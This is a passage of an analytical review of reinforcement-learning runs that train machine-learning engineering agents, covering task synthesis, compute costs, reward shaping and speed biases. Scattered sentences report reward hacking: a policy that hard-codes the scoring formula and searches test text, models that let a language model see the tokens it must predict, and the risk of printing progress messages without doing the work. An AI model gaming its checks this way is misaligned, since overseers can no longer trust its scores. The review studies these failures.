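4. A model writes the task description, leaving out the hidden rule and the answers.

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,200 task specifications. The data programs worked for 1,119 of them, after up to five attempts each, and 1,106 of those also got a working scoring program. A final check required the thresholds to be in the right order, with gold the hardest to reach, and a dummy submission to score below gold. This left 912 tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation.

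The final check is fairly loose because a task passes even if the random predictions in the dummy submission would beat the bronze threshold. An agent could then earn part of the reward on such a task by guessing.

Small test sets are another source of error, because some attempts will cross a threshold by luck. The road-damage task has 147 images for training and testing combined. If 50 of them are for testing, one image changes accuracy by two percentage points. The task's actual metric gives rare kinds of damage as much weight as common ones, so an image of a rare kind can change the score by more.

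The tasks separate strong models from weak ones. On a sample of 64 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its comparisons with three other models. DeepSeek-V3 won 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25.5%. The rewards are therefore informative on average, even if individual rewards are noisy.

### What smaller datasets save

Zhou and colleagues measured execution time with code that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. The average was 196.17 seconds on the original tasks and 14.31 seconds on the synthetic ones. Their settings give the 6,400 episodes of the earlier example if the batch size counts tasks. If every episode had 20 turns and every turn ran code, execution would take

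6,400 × 20 × 14.31 s ≈ 510 H200-hours

on the synthetic tasks and about 7,000 H200-hours on the original ones. Per episode, that is 0.08 and 1.09 H200-hours.

Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether the batch of 16 refers to tasks or episodes. If it refers to episodes, the run had only 1,600 episodes, and the totals fall to about 130 and 1,700 H200-hours. Their training curves also stop at 80 updates, and each total would be a fifth lower if training ended there. The compute per episode is the same in all these cases.

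| Episode | Number of episodes | Compute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One script on an MLE-Dojo task (measured) | 25,600 | 0.15 RTX 4090-hours for execution, plus 0.03 H200-hours |
| 20 turns on a synthetic task (estimate) | 6,400 or 1,600 | 0.08 H200-hours, execution only |
| 20 turns on an original MLE-bench task (estimate) | 6,400 or 1,600 | 1.09 H200-hours, execution only |

The saving in GPU time is smaller if the GPU stays reserved while the policy writes its next script. If writing takes 30 seconds per turn, an episode would hold its GPU for about 15 minutes on a synthetic task, with the GPU idle for two-thirds of that time, and about 75 minutes on an original task. The synthetic tasks would then reduce GPU time per episode by a factor of about 5 instead of 14.

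Shrinking the datasets further would probably save little time. The original tasks have about 4 million samples on average and most synthetic ones have 120 to 150, a reduction by a factor of roughly 30,000, but execution time fell only by a factor of 14. Much of the remaining 14 seconds probably goes to work that does not depend on the amount of data, such as loading software libraries.

This kind of training on the original tasks would take 7,000 H200-hours, or four and a half days on 64 GPUs, although Zhou and colleagues call it infeasible. That estimate uses the average episode length, and a synchronous run would take longer because it has to wait for the slowest episode in each batch. If that episode took 5 hours, 100 updates would take three weeks. If the policy learned to train larger models, its code would also run for longer than Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. Training on the original tasks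 would be slow and expensive, but a large company could afford it.

### Two or three extra medals

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the 60 original tasks, and also tried the two in sequence. These are the numbers of medals on the 22 tasks of MLE-Bench-Lite:

| Model size | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
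|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues present these results as relative improvements of 20.3% to 66.9% over fine-tuning. The smallest improvement was from 5 medals to 6, and the largest was from 3 to 5.

Differences this small could easily be luck. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model kept its three medals and added two. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, both changes would be gains a quarter of the time. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation for one trained model was also about two medals.

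The results are more convincing together than individually, because all three model sizes won more medals after reinforcement learning, and the number of tasks on which they beat the median human rose from 4 to 6, 6 and 8 respectively. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because examples from 60 tasks are very few compared with the 14,000 that Cai and colleagues used.

The gains also carried over to other scaffolds, but unevenly. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's medal count from 4 to 6 with the AIRA scaffold but left it at 3 with AIDE. On 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, its average score (based on the share of human competitors it beat) rose from 29.12 to 38.56 with MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, but only from 25.99 to 28.72 with AIDE. Some of what the policy learned may therefore be how to work in a simple loop of writing and running code, which helps less when the scaffold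 already organizes the work.

### Why the reward needs intermediate steps

An episode that takes little compute is still useless for training if its reward carries no information. Zhou and colleagues repeated their training with a sparse reward, which gave 0.1 for the required format, 0.9 for reaching gold, and no credit for lesser results. The 8-, 14- and 30-billion-parameter models then won 3, 4 and 3 medals, the same as without training.

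Gold medals are so rare early in training that most groups of attempts would contain none, leaving the algorithm only the format to learn from. The 30-billion-parameter model submitted valid predictions on 86.4% of tasks after training with the sparse reward and on all of them after training with the original reward. Awarding points for a valid file and for each threshold adds almost no computation to grading, because the scoring program already calculates the score.

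### Updating between experiments

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on full-size Kaggle tasks. Each attempt had one H200 and up to 12 hours. To get rewards sooner, they divided each attempt into windows. A window contains everything the policy does between one experiment's result and the next, such as studying the errors, editing the code and launching a new run. Each window gets its own reward when its experiment finishes, so the trainer can use it while the attempt continues.

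The reward is −1 if the agent's code fails and −0.6 if it runs but produces nothing that can be scored. A valid submission earns −0.4 if it falls short of a medal, 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold. Du and colleagues add 0.2 if the score improved on the previous valid one and subtract 0.2 if it got worse.

If an agent runs 12 one-hour experiments in an attempt, GRPO on full episodes gets one reward from those 12 GPU-hours, while training on windows gets 12. Du and colleagues use 32 windows per update, which in this example would take 32 H200-hours, compared with 384 for 32 complete attempts.

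Windows also remove the need for groups. The training algorithm uses the reward itself, without comparing it to a group average, to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage the policy's actions. An experiment therefore isn't wasted when other attempts get the same score. But when the policy always wins gold on a task, the algorithm keeps strongly encouraging its actions, so the run uses compute to reinforce what the policy already does.

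Du and colleagues found that the trainer was idle, waiting for data, 87.6% of the time with GRPO on full episodes and 39.3% of the time with windows. The share of time it spent on updates was therefore about five times as large with windows.

The final medal rates on MLE-Bench-Lite also favour windows:

| Stage or method | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.9% |
| After fine-tuning on general agent tasks | 47.0% |
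| After further fine-tuning on research tasks | 62.1% |
| Then GRPO on full episodes | 56.1% |
| Then a method based on PPO, with only the final reward | 60.6% |
| Then windows | 72.7% |

All three reinforcement learning methods started from the 62.1% model, so training on full episodes brought no improvement. It may not have lowered performance either, since the standard error for GRPO was 5.5 points. Du and colleagues do not report the number of updates or the total compute, so readers cannot calculate a cost per window. GRPO may have completed fewer updates because its trainer waited so long.

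About 70% of the total gain came from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning started. Producing the fine-tuning examples also took compute. Du and colleagues kept 636 attempts at research tasks by two larger models, 412 of them on Kaggle-style tasks. If each of those 412 had used a GPU for the full 12 hours, together they would have taken about 4,900 GPU-hours, not counting the attempts the researchers discarded.

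*Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes the same windowed method, again after two stages of fine-tuning. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes an approach closer to single-turn training, in which a model is trained to draft, improve, debug and combine solutions. A separate search program organizes these steps into a longer attempt.

### What short episodes may not teach

Zhou and colleagues capped each execution at 90 seconds in training, so their policy could not learn much about dividing limited time between experiments, as researchers must. If an execution ran longer, they left the whole episode out of the update, so the policy got no penalty for slow code. In the final tests, each execution could take up to four hours, 160 times as long.

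An agent may also learn the wrong methods from tiny datasets. With 150 images, a simple model with hand-designed features may beat a large neural network, but with 100,000 the neural network often does better. An agent that has practised only on tiny datasets has little reason to learn how to train large models efficiently.

Single-turn training can undervalue experiments that provide useful information without improving the score. For example, an engineer might train a model on half of the data to find out whether collecting more would help. Under Cai and colleagues' reward, this script would earn less than one that made a small immediate improvement, because the reward does not count the results of later steps. Windows have the same limitation, although they let the policy practise in states it reached after hours of its own work.

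Despite these gaps, training on short episodes improved performance on full-size tasks. It cut the average number of steps Cai and colleagues' model needed to produce its first valid submission from 18.48 to 3.67, and raised the medal rate for those submissions from 10.71% to 27.27%. After its first submission, the trained model gained another 24 points over the rest of the 12 hours, compared with 17 for the untrained model. It kept improving throughout, whereas the untrained model mostly levelled off within six hours.

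Cai and colleagues describe this as sustained improvement over long attempts. However, the scaffold selected each step (drafting, debugging or improving) based on the last result, so the policy could do well by being good at each step, without planning the whole attempt.

Zhou and colleagues' policy had to manage more of the process itself. In tests, the medal rate of the 30-billion-parameter model with both kinds of training kept rising up to 30 turns, beyond the 20 it had in training. Beyond 30 turns, it fell because the history no longer fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The agent often began to repeat itself, even though the researchers removed old messages about failed code.

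MLE-Bench-Lite is also an easy test of long attempts. Its tasks come from the least complex part of MLE-bench, and Chan and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer could do each in less than two hours. Good results on it show that skills learned in short episodes carry over to larger datasets, but provide little evidence about projects that require planning over days.

Direct comparisons have so far favoured shorter feedback loops over full episodes. Liu and colleagues and Du and colleagues each trained the same starting model both ways, and full episodes did worse in both studies. But Liu and colleagues stopped after 39 updates, which may be too few for a method that gets only one reward per attempt. Full episodes might still catch up in a much longer run, but that would take many more GPU-hours.

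## Experiments on how run time changes what the agent learns

For the same task, one script may fit a simple statistical model in a second while another trains a neural network for ten minutes. If the training system gives their results unequal weight because of this difference in run time, the policy learns to prefer some methods for reasons unrelated to their scores. Two papers examine this problem on machine-learning tasks. The earlier one tries to stop training from favouring fast scripts, while the later one makes speed part of the goal.

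### Why fast scripts can dominate the updates

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a policy on single-turn episodes in which it writes one complete script. Suppose the policy chooses a script of type x with probability π(x), and the script takes Δt_x to run. They estimate that in a training period of length T, an asynchronous system collects about

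n_x = π(x) × T / Δt_x

results of that type. Each result contributes to the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the policy's weights. The total contribution of type x is

G_x = (π(x) × T / Δt_x) × ∇log π(x) × A_x

where A_x is the average advantage and ∇log π(x) is the direction that makes x more likely. Because of the division by Δt_x, a script that runs ten times as fast has ten times the influence.

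Suppose the policy writes a fast script 40% of the time and a slow one 40% of the time. The other 20% of scripts crash, which lowers the average reward enough to give both working types positive advantages. The table leaves out ∇log π(x), which has the same size for both types in this example.

| | Fast script | Slow script |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Advantage | 0.2 | 0.5 |
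| Results in 100 minutes | 40 | 4 |
| Total contribution | 8 | 2 |
| Total contribution, weighted by duration | 8 | 20 |

Without weighting, training encourages the fast script four times as strongly, although the slow one does better. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each result's contribution by its execution time, so that Δt_x cancels:

G'_x = π(x) × T × ∇log π(x) × A_x

The slow script now contributes 2.5 times as much as the fast one, which is the ratio of their advantages. In practice, each execution time is divided by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

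Being sampled more often helps a fast script only when its advantage is positive, because negative advantages also count more often. The risk that the policy learns to favor fast scripts is greatest early in training, when many scripts crash. Any working script is then above average, and the fast ones receive most of the positive updates. Once most scripts work, a mediocre fast script may fall below average, but by then the policy may rarely write slow ones.

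The formula for n_x also assumes that 40% of the workers' time goes to each type of script, which is not true in many asynchronous systems. A worker that finishes one script normally gets another from the policy, which chooses both types equally often. The slow scripts therefore take up most of the worker's time, but in the long run both types return the same number of results. Weighting by duration would then give the slow type ten times the influence it should have.

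The bias occurs when the system updates the policy before the slow results arrive. The system in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) builds each batch from the next B episodes to finish, so its first batches will contain mostly short ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, identifies this problem at start-up. Its remedy is to generate several batches' worth of episodes before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish.

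If a system discards unfinished episodes, the bias never goes away. *DORA* describes this practice as one of the two main approaches to asynchronous training. Yang and colleagues' published algorithm may do the same. It starts m × B scripts in each iteration and updates the policy as soon as B have finished, but they do not say what happens to the rest. If a system starts 128 fast scripts and 128 slow ones and keeps the first 128 results, it keeps none of the slow ones. Weighting by duration cannot correct this, because there are no slow results left to weight.

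### The collapse to one-second scripts

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks from MLE-bench. They used proximal policy optimization with 128 scripts per update. Each run took one to three days on eight A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100), or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. One run on each of the 12 tasks would take about 2,300 to 6,900 A100-hours, and they repeated each run three times.

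The paper's settings list 100 epochs. If an epoch is a single batch, a run has 12,800 episodes and uses 0.015 to 0.045 A100-hours per episode. The paper does not state whether the same GPUs also ran the agent's scripts, so the total compute may be higher.

The experiment used only tasks on which the untrained model could produce a valid solution within 128 attempts, since otherwise there would be no score to learn from. It therefore provides no evidence that training works on tasks the model cannot yet do at all.

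The collapse happened on a task to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeed. With ordinary asynchronous training, the average execution time fell sharply, and the policy settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The script ran in under a second and scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The full method found a slower solution that searched over settings for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). It took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

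With duration weighting, the policy found slower methods such as gradient boosting, which also combines many decision trees. Average execution time still tended to fall during training, but more slowly. This may be harmless, because a policy can also learn to write the same method more efficiently.

The weighting's effect on final scores is less clear. Yang and colleagues also had the policy revise one of its earlier solutions in half of the episodes. On the pizza task, the agent scored 0.663 with these revisions and 0.643 without them. The second figure appears to include duration weighting. If it does, weighting alone barely improved on the collapsed policy's 0.64. Across the 12 tasks, revision raised scores by 8% on average, but about three quarters of that gain came from one task, identifying plants from their leaves.

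### Partial credit for unfinished work

Yang and colleagues use partial credit to distinguish a script that fails while loading the data from one that fails while saving its predictions, since neither produces a score. An untrained copy of the agent's model adds print statements to each script, such as "loaded data" or "trained model". A script that fails gets −10, plus 0.1 for each of these messages it prints, so one that prints four before crashing would get −9.6. A valid submission gets its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

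The copy has to stay fixed. If the policy being trained added the messages, it could learn to print "trained model" without training one.

Average scores rose and levelled off sooner with partial credit. Without it, a larger number of runs never produced a valid solution. On a task about finding the phrase that expresses a tweet's sentiment, the policy learned to code the scoring formula itself and search the test text for the best phrase, without using machine learning. Shortcuts like this also run quickly, so a lack of intermediate rewards and a bias towards fast scripts can both push the policy towards them.

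### Comparison with larger models

The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat several much larger prompted models on 8 of the 12 tasks. On average, it outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% and GPT-4o by 24%. The larger models started ahead on many tasks, but the small one overtook them as training continued.

This comparison favors reinforcement learning. The reward was the score on the test data, which MLE-bench normally hides from agents until they have finished. Yang and colleagues then reported the best of 128 final scripts, chosen by the same score. Training also took at least 192 GPU-hours, while most of the prompted agents had MLE-bench's usual 24 GPU-hours on slower A10s.

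Each model was trained on a single competition, and the paper leaves generalization to future work. The extra compute might be worthwhile if a trained model could solve other tasks, but a laboratory using this method would have to train again for each one. The method is therefore closer to a compute-intensive search for one good solution than to teaching an agent to do research.

### Charging each script for its time

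Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat time as a cost. Their goal is the highest long-run reward per unit of time:

ρ = average reward / average execution time

They train the policy on a relative reward, which subtracts what the time would have earned at the current estimated rate:

relative reward = reward − estimated rate × execution time

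A slow script is then worth running only if it earns more than other scripts would have earned in the same time. The best achievable rate is unknown at first, so the method alternates between estimating the rate and improving the policy. Four options from their simulations illustrate how this works:

| Option | Reward | Time | Relative reward at rate 0 | At rate 0.3 | At rate 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
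| Best rate | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Near miss | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Slow, high reward | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.525 |
| Fast, low reward | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 |

With no penalty for run time, the slow option scores highest, but it earns only 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 per unit of time. With a penalty of 0.3 per unit of time, the near miss scores highest, and its rate is 0.475. Raising the penalty to 0.475 makes the first option score highest, and its rate of 0.5 is the best available. Tian and Yang prove that this procedure reaches the best rate in a finite number of steps if each rate estimate is exact. In real training, they estimate the rate from past scripts.

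If a crashed script received a reward of 0, a script that crashed immediately would have the highest relative reward, because it would use the least time. Tian and Yang therefore give every failed script a reward of −10 and count its run time as the full time limit.

### Gains on Kaggle tasks

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of the 22 tasks in MLE-Bench-Lite, with 128 scripts per update. Each script could run for up to 600 seconds, or 1,200 seconds on four tasks with large datasets. Scripts had two processor cores and no dedicated GPU, while the policy used two A100s. The baseline's reward was the task score alone, with the same −10 for failures. In both versions, the policy revised its best earlier scripts, and the prompt asked for efficient code.

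With the relative reward, scores were 19.2% higher on average across the 20 tasks left after Tian and Yang dropped those with the largest and smallest improvements. They compared the scripts' average scores after equal cumulative execution time. A policy that writes faster scripts gets through more rounds of revision and training in that time, so the 19.2% is the gain within a time budget, which could differ from the gain in the best score the agent can reach.

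The budget does not include the time spent generating scripts or updating the policy. On a task about predicting which author wrote a horror story, an example script from the baseline ran for 13 seconds and one from the new method ran for 5 seconds. With scripts this short, generation and updates may well take longer than execution, so faster execution could reduce the total time only slightly. The faster script was also more accurate, with a prediction error of 0.469 instead of 0.727.

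### Gains on a language-model speedrun

Tian and Yang also tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Training ends when the model's loss, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, falls to 3.28. The policy proposed changes to past contest entries, and GPT 5.6 Terra, a larger OpenAI model, wrote the code. Each attempt could use eight A100s for up to 1,500 seconds, or 3.3 GPU-hours.

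The reported 85.7% gain is in the margin below the target loss at the end of the time budget, not in training speed. For example, if the baseline finished 0.007 below the 3.28 target, a margin 85.7% larger would be 0.013.

The baseline also rewarded speed. Its reward fell by 1 for each second taken to reach the target loss and rose by 20 for each 0.001 of loss below the target, down to a loss of 3.25. The experiment therefore compares two ways of rewarding speed and does not test whether rewarding speed helps.

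The evidence is also thin, with two repetitions of ten updates each. Even training runs this short can take a lot of compute when every episode trains a language model. Each repetition involved 640 attempts, which could take up to 2,133 A100-hours, or up to 53 hours with five groups of eight GPUs working in parallel.

### When speed should count

On the pizza task, the two methods would favor different solutions. Logistic regression yields a reward of about 0.64 per second, while the random forest yields 0.66 in 115 seconds, or 0.006 per second. A policy that maximizes the reward rate should therefore choose logistic regression, which Yang and colleagues regard as a failure.

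Adding up rewards in this way makes little sense if the goal is one good model. Running logistic regression 115 times would earn about 74 in total, but the best model would still score 0.64. The total is more meaningful if the reward measures new progress, such as the improvement over the best solution so far. Otherwise the reward per second depends heavily on which score counts as zero. Submitting the same prediction for every pizza request scores 0.5, so a script that did this in half a second would earn 1 per second, a higher rate than either real model. Tian and Yang use scores of this type directly as rewards on 15 of their tasks.

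Removing the bias against slow scripts makes sense when only the quality of the result matters. For example, a laboratory looking for a training method to use for years can justify a longer experiment for a small improvement. But if a GPU that finishes early can start another useful experiment, penalizing run time is the better choice. This is common in research, where testing ten ideas quickly may be more useful than testing one thoroughly.

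A laboratory can pursue both aims by first making sure that slow results reach the trainer in the right proportion, and then subtracting a time penalty that it has chosen deliberately. Otherwise, the sampling bias adds a further penalty of unknown size. The chosen penalty doesn't have to equal the estimated reward rate. At 0.01 points per hour, the random forest would lose only 0.0003 points for its 115 seconds, and it would still beat logistic regression.

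For compute-heavy experiments, the penalty should also depend on GPU-hours. Tian and Yang penalize elapsed time, which works in their tests because every script on a task has the same hardware. If agents could choose how many GPUs to use, an hour on eight would incur the same penalty as an hour on one, which would create an incentive to use all eight.

### What a hard time limit does

A hard limit penalizes run time only when a script exceeds it. With a limit of 600 seconds, a script that needs 601 gets the same reward as one that crashes, however good its model would have been.

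The penalty also affects methods that usually finish in time. Suppose logistic regression always earns 0.64, and a random forest earns 0.66 when it finishes and −10 when it runs out of time. If q is the probability of running out of time, the two have the same expected reward when

0.66 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 0.64

which gives q ≈ 0.0019. The random forest loses its advantage if it exceeds the limit more than about once in 530 runs. A policy trained with this penalty would learn to stay well below the limit, even where the extra minutes would improve the score.

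Weighting by duration can push the policy further away from slow methods, even though it is meant to protect them. A script that the system stops at the time limit has the longest possible execution time, so if the system counts it as a failure, its negative advantage gets the largest weight. With a 600-second limit and an average execution time of 60 seconds, that weight is ten times the usual one.

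Leaving such episodes out of the update, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 90-second limit, avoids the penalty, but the policy still gets no reward for a slow method that works. In the NanoGPT experiment, if a run reached the limit but had already reported a valid loss, Tian and Yang scored it on the loss it had achieved. The same rule could work for many research tasks if agents saved usable results as they went. It would still favour fast methods when a larger model overtakes a smaller one only after the limit.

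Limits on staleness can act as implicit time limits, since they also favour quick experiments. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* drops an episode if too few of its tokens come from recent versions of the policy. This could exclude episodes in which the agent writes its code at the start and then waits ten hours for the result.

Raising the limit avoids many of these problems but makes training slower. Tian and Yang ran 16 of each batch's 128 scripts at a time, so a batch could take up to 80 minutes with a ten-minute limit and up to eight hours with a one-hour limit.

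## Training runs on language-model research and paper replication

Most of the training runs described so far used Kaggle tasks, where a script often finishes within minutes on one GPU. Experiments on language models usually need more hardware and time, but two groups have trained policies on this kind of research. One ran a full experiment, on up to eight GPUs, for every idea the policy proposed. The other gave each episode one-seventh of a GPU and accepted scaled-down versions of published results.

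### An automated executor for research ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, split the work between a policy that proposes ideas and an automated executor that tests them. The policy writes an idea in plain language, with a short description of the code changes. The executor then works in three steps:

1. A coding model receives the idea and the existing code, and writes ten versions of the change in parallel. It can revise each version up to twice if the change doesn't fit into the existing code. The first version that fits goes on to the next step.
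2. A scheduler finds free GPUs for the experiment.
3. A worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the code crashes, the worker stops and the idea earns a reward of 0.

Si and colleagues gave the policy two research problems. The pre-training problem is to improve a program that trains a 124-million-parameter language model on web text. The program is adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun, which Tian and Yang also used. Each experiment trains the model for 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the final loss. The post-training problem is to improve a program that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using GRPO, the same algorithm that trains the policy. The reward is the highest accuracy the small model reaches on validation problems.

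The policy could propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture. Early in development, some models changed attention so that the small language model had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and had the small model predict one token at a time in the final check.

### The cost of one update

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote one idea per episode, in a single turn. Every episode on a problem began from the same prompt, so each update used one large group. In the table, T is the time limit, in hours, for a post-training experiment.

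| | Post-training | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per update | 256 | 128 |
| GPUs per experiment | 1 | 8 |
| GPUs needed at once | 256 | 1,024 |
| Time limit | T hours | 25 minutes |
| GPU-hours per episode | T | 3.33 |
| GPU-hours per update | 256 × T | 427 |
| Updates | 40 | 68 |
| Episodes in the run | 10,240 | 8,704 |
| GPU-hours in the run | 10,240 × T | 29,000 |

Si and colleagues say the post-training time limit is fixed but don't state it. If it were also 25 minutes, the run would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. The totals are upper bounds, because an experiment that crashes early frees its GPUs. They also exclude the compute used by the policy and by the coding model, which wrote at least 87,000 versions of code changes for the pre-training run.

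With 1,024 GPUs, the pre-training experiments for 68 updates would take at least 28 hours. With 64 GPUs, only eight experiments could run at a time, and the same updates would take 19 days. Much of this compute comes from the large groups, which Si and colleagues chose to stabilize training. A group of eight would have needed only 27 GPU-hours per update.

They don't name the GPU model in their description of the reinforcement learning runs. The unchanged program reached a loss of 3.255 in the 25-minute experiments, but in a separate test on eight H100s it took 35.9 minutes to reach the easier target of 3.28. The executor may therefore have used faster GPUs than H100s. If so, pricing the 29,000 hours as H100-hours would understate the cost.

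### A higher average but no better ideas

Training raised the average reward on both problems. Average accuracy on the post-training problem rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 updates, and average reward on the pre-training problem rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 updates. The best reward in each update fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

These averages count failed ideas as 0, so they can rise simply because more of the code runs. If every working pre-training idea only matched the unchanged program, which scores 1 / 3.255 ≈ 0.307, the observed rise would mean that the share of working ideas grew from 63% to 80%. On post-training, even the final average was well below the unchanged program's 48.0%.

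The policy learned to keep proposing the same ideas. At the start of the pre-training run, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, either swapping the type of normalization inside the network or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. At 3.33 GPU-hours each, those 119 ideas used about 400 of the 427 GPU-hours in that update to test changes whose effects were already largely known from earlier experiments.

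The policy's reasoning also became shorter during training. Si and colleagues found that, in the first 20 updates, ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which the coding model is more likely to implement incorrectly.

### Evolutionary search on the same executor

Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model proposes a batch of ideas, the executor tests them, and the results go into the prompts for the next round. In the second round, half of the prompts contain successful ideas and an instruction to combine their strengths. The other half contain a random sample of earlier ideas and an instruction to propose something different. The share of combining prompts grows in later rounds.

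They ran ten rounds each with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The search figures below are for one model.

| | Evolutionary search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training experiments | 800 | 8,704 |
| GPU-hours at the limit | 2,700 | 29,000 |
| Best pre-training result | Loss fell from 3.255 to 3.141 | No upward trend |
| Post-training experiments | 500 | 10,240 |
| Best post-training result | Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4% | No upward trend |

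Si and colleagues tested the best pre-training idea on eight H100s, where it reached the target loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. The best human entry in the speedrun took 2.1 minutes, so the search had found only a small part of the possible speedup. On the post-training task, the search's best result was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem.

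Reinforcement learning used about 11 times as many experiments as a single search on pre-training, and about 20 times as many on post-training. The best results came from different models, so it is fairer to count all three searches, which lowers the ratios to about 4 and 7. The 800 experiments in one pre-training search would be enough for only six reinforcement-learning updates, and the 500 in one post-training search would be enough for only two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its 69.4% solution in the third round of search, after at most 150 experiments.

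Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while the other two models levelled off early. The feedback still helped in Si and colleagues' test of GPT-5 on pre-training, where search found clearly better ideas than asking for 160 or 240 independent ones, with the same number of experiments.

### Too few episodes, the wrong objective or a poor setup?

A shortage of episodes is the least convincing explanation. The pre-training policy had almost stopped proposing new ideas by the last update, and more updates with the same reward would have done little to encourage new ones.

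The objective explains more, because GRPO raises the expected reward and the pre-training reward strongly favored safe ideas. A failed idea earned 0, the unchanged program 0.307, and the best idea from any search 1 / 3.141 ≈ 0.318. Getting the code to run therefore added about 27 times as much reward as the best improvement found by search.

Suppose a safe idea always runs and matches the unchanged program, while a bold one would equal the search record but runs only with probability q. They have the same expected reward when

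q × 0.318 = 0.307

which gives q ≈ 0.965. The policy should therefore choose the safe idea unless the bold one runs more than 96% of the time. When Si and colleagues tested ideas from several models with GPT-5 as the coding model, between 42% and 78% of them ran.

Rewarding ideas only for their improvement over the unchanged program, with 0 for everything else, would remove this incentive. A bold idea that ran one time in ten would still be better than a safe one that changed nothing. But early updates would depend on the few ideas that beat the existing code.

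The reward scale can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because the best result didn't improve on the post-training task either. On that task, the unchanged program earned 0.48 and the best program found by search earned 0.694, so a bold idea that could match that score needed to run only about 69% of the time to be worth proposing.

The setup also put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. The reinforcement learning runs trained a 30-billion-parameter open model, while the searches used some of the strongest models then available. Si and colleagues did not run the search with the smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method. The model also received earlier results during search, while the policy in the main reinforcement learning runs received only the original code. Some good ideas probably earned a reward of 0 because the coding model failed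 to implement them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas ran 84% of the time when it wrote the code itself, but 42% of the time when GPT-5 did.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on post-training. Adding earlier results to the prompt gave no significant gain in the first updates. A bonus for longer answers stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, but rewards weren't much better than in the main run. They stopped all three attempts early, so these results are weak evidence of what a full run would have achieved.

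Search produces a better program for one problem, then starts from scratch on the next. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce a model that is better at research, which could justify far more experiments if the skill transferred to other problems. But a run with a single prompt does little to train the policy in anything beyond what to propose for that one program.

### Replicating figures on a slice of a GPU

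*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI laboratory Inherent, 2026) used many different tasks and much smaller experiments. The researchers built 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and on AI for science. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and asked the agent to reproduce the experiment behind it. They trained the agent on the 242 machine-learning tasks and held out the 68 AI-for-science tasks for testing.

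The agent gets one-seventh of an H200 GPU, internet access and a time limit. Few of the original experiments would fit within that compute and time, so the agent has to design a smaller experiment that tests the same claim. The policy, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, can delegate programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Falck and colleagues call the trained agent Faraday.

Each update used eight attempts at each of 10 tasks, or 80 episodes. The limit was 30 minutes at first and 60 minutes later:

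| Updates | Time limit | Episodes | H200-hours per episode | H200-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–382 | 30 minutes | 30,560 | 0.07 | 2,200 |
| 383–659 | 60 minutes | 22,160 | 0.14 | 3,200 |
| All | | 52,720 | 0.10 on average | 5,300 |

This run had six times as many episodes as Si and colleagues' pre-training run, but its experiments used less than a fifth as many GPU-hours. Twelve H200s could host all 80 episodes of an update at once. Falck and colleagues say they limited time and hardware partly to get enough episodes per day, and partly because testing small versions of ideas quickly is a useful skill in itself.

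Training was asynchronous, and each episode came from a version of the model at most three to six updates old. If every update had waited for 80 episodes that ran to their time limit, the run would have taken at least 19 days.

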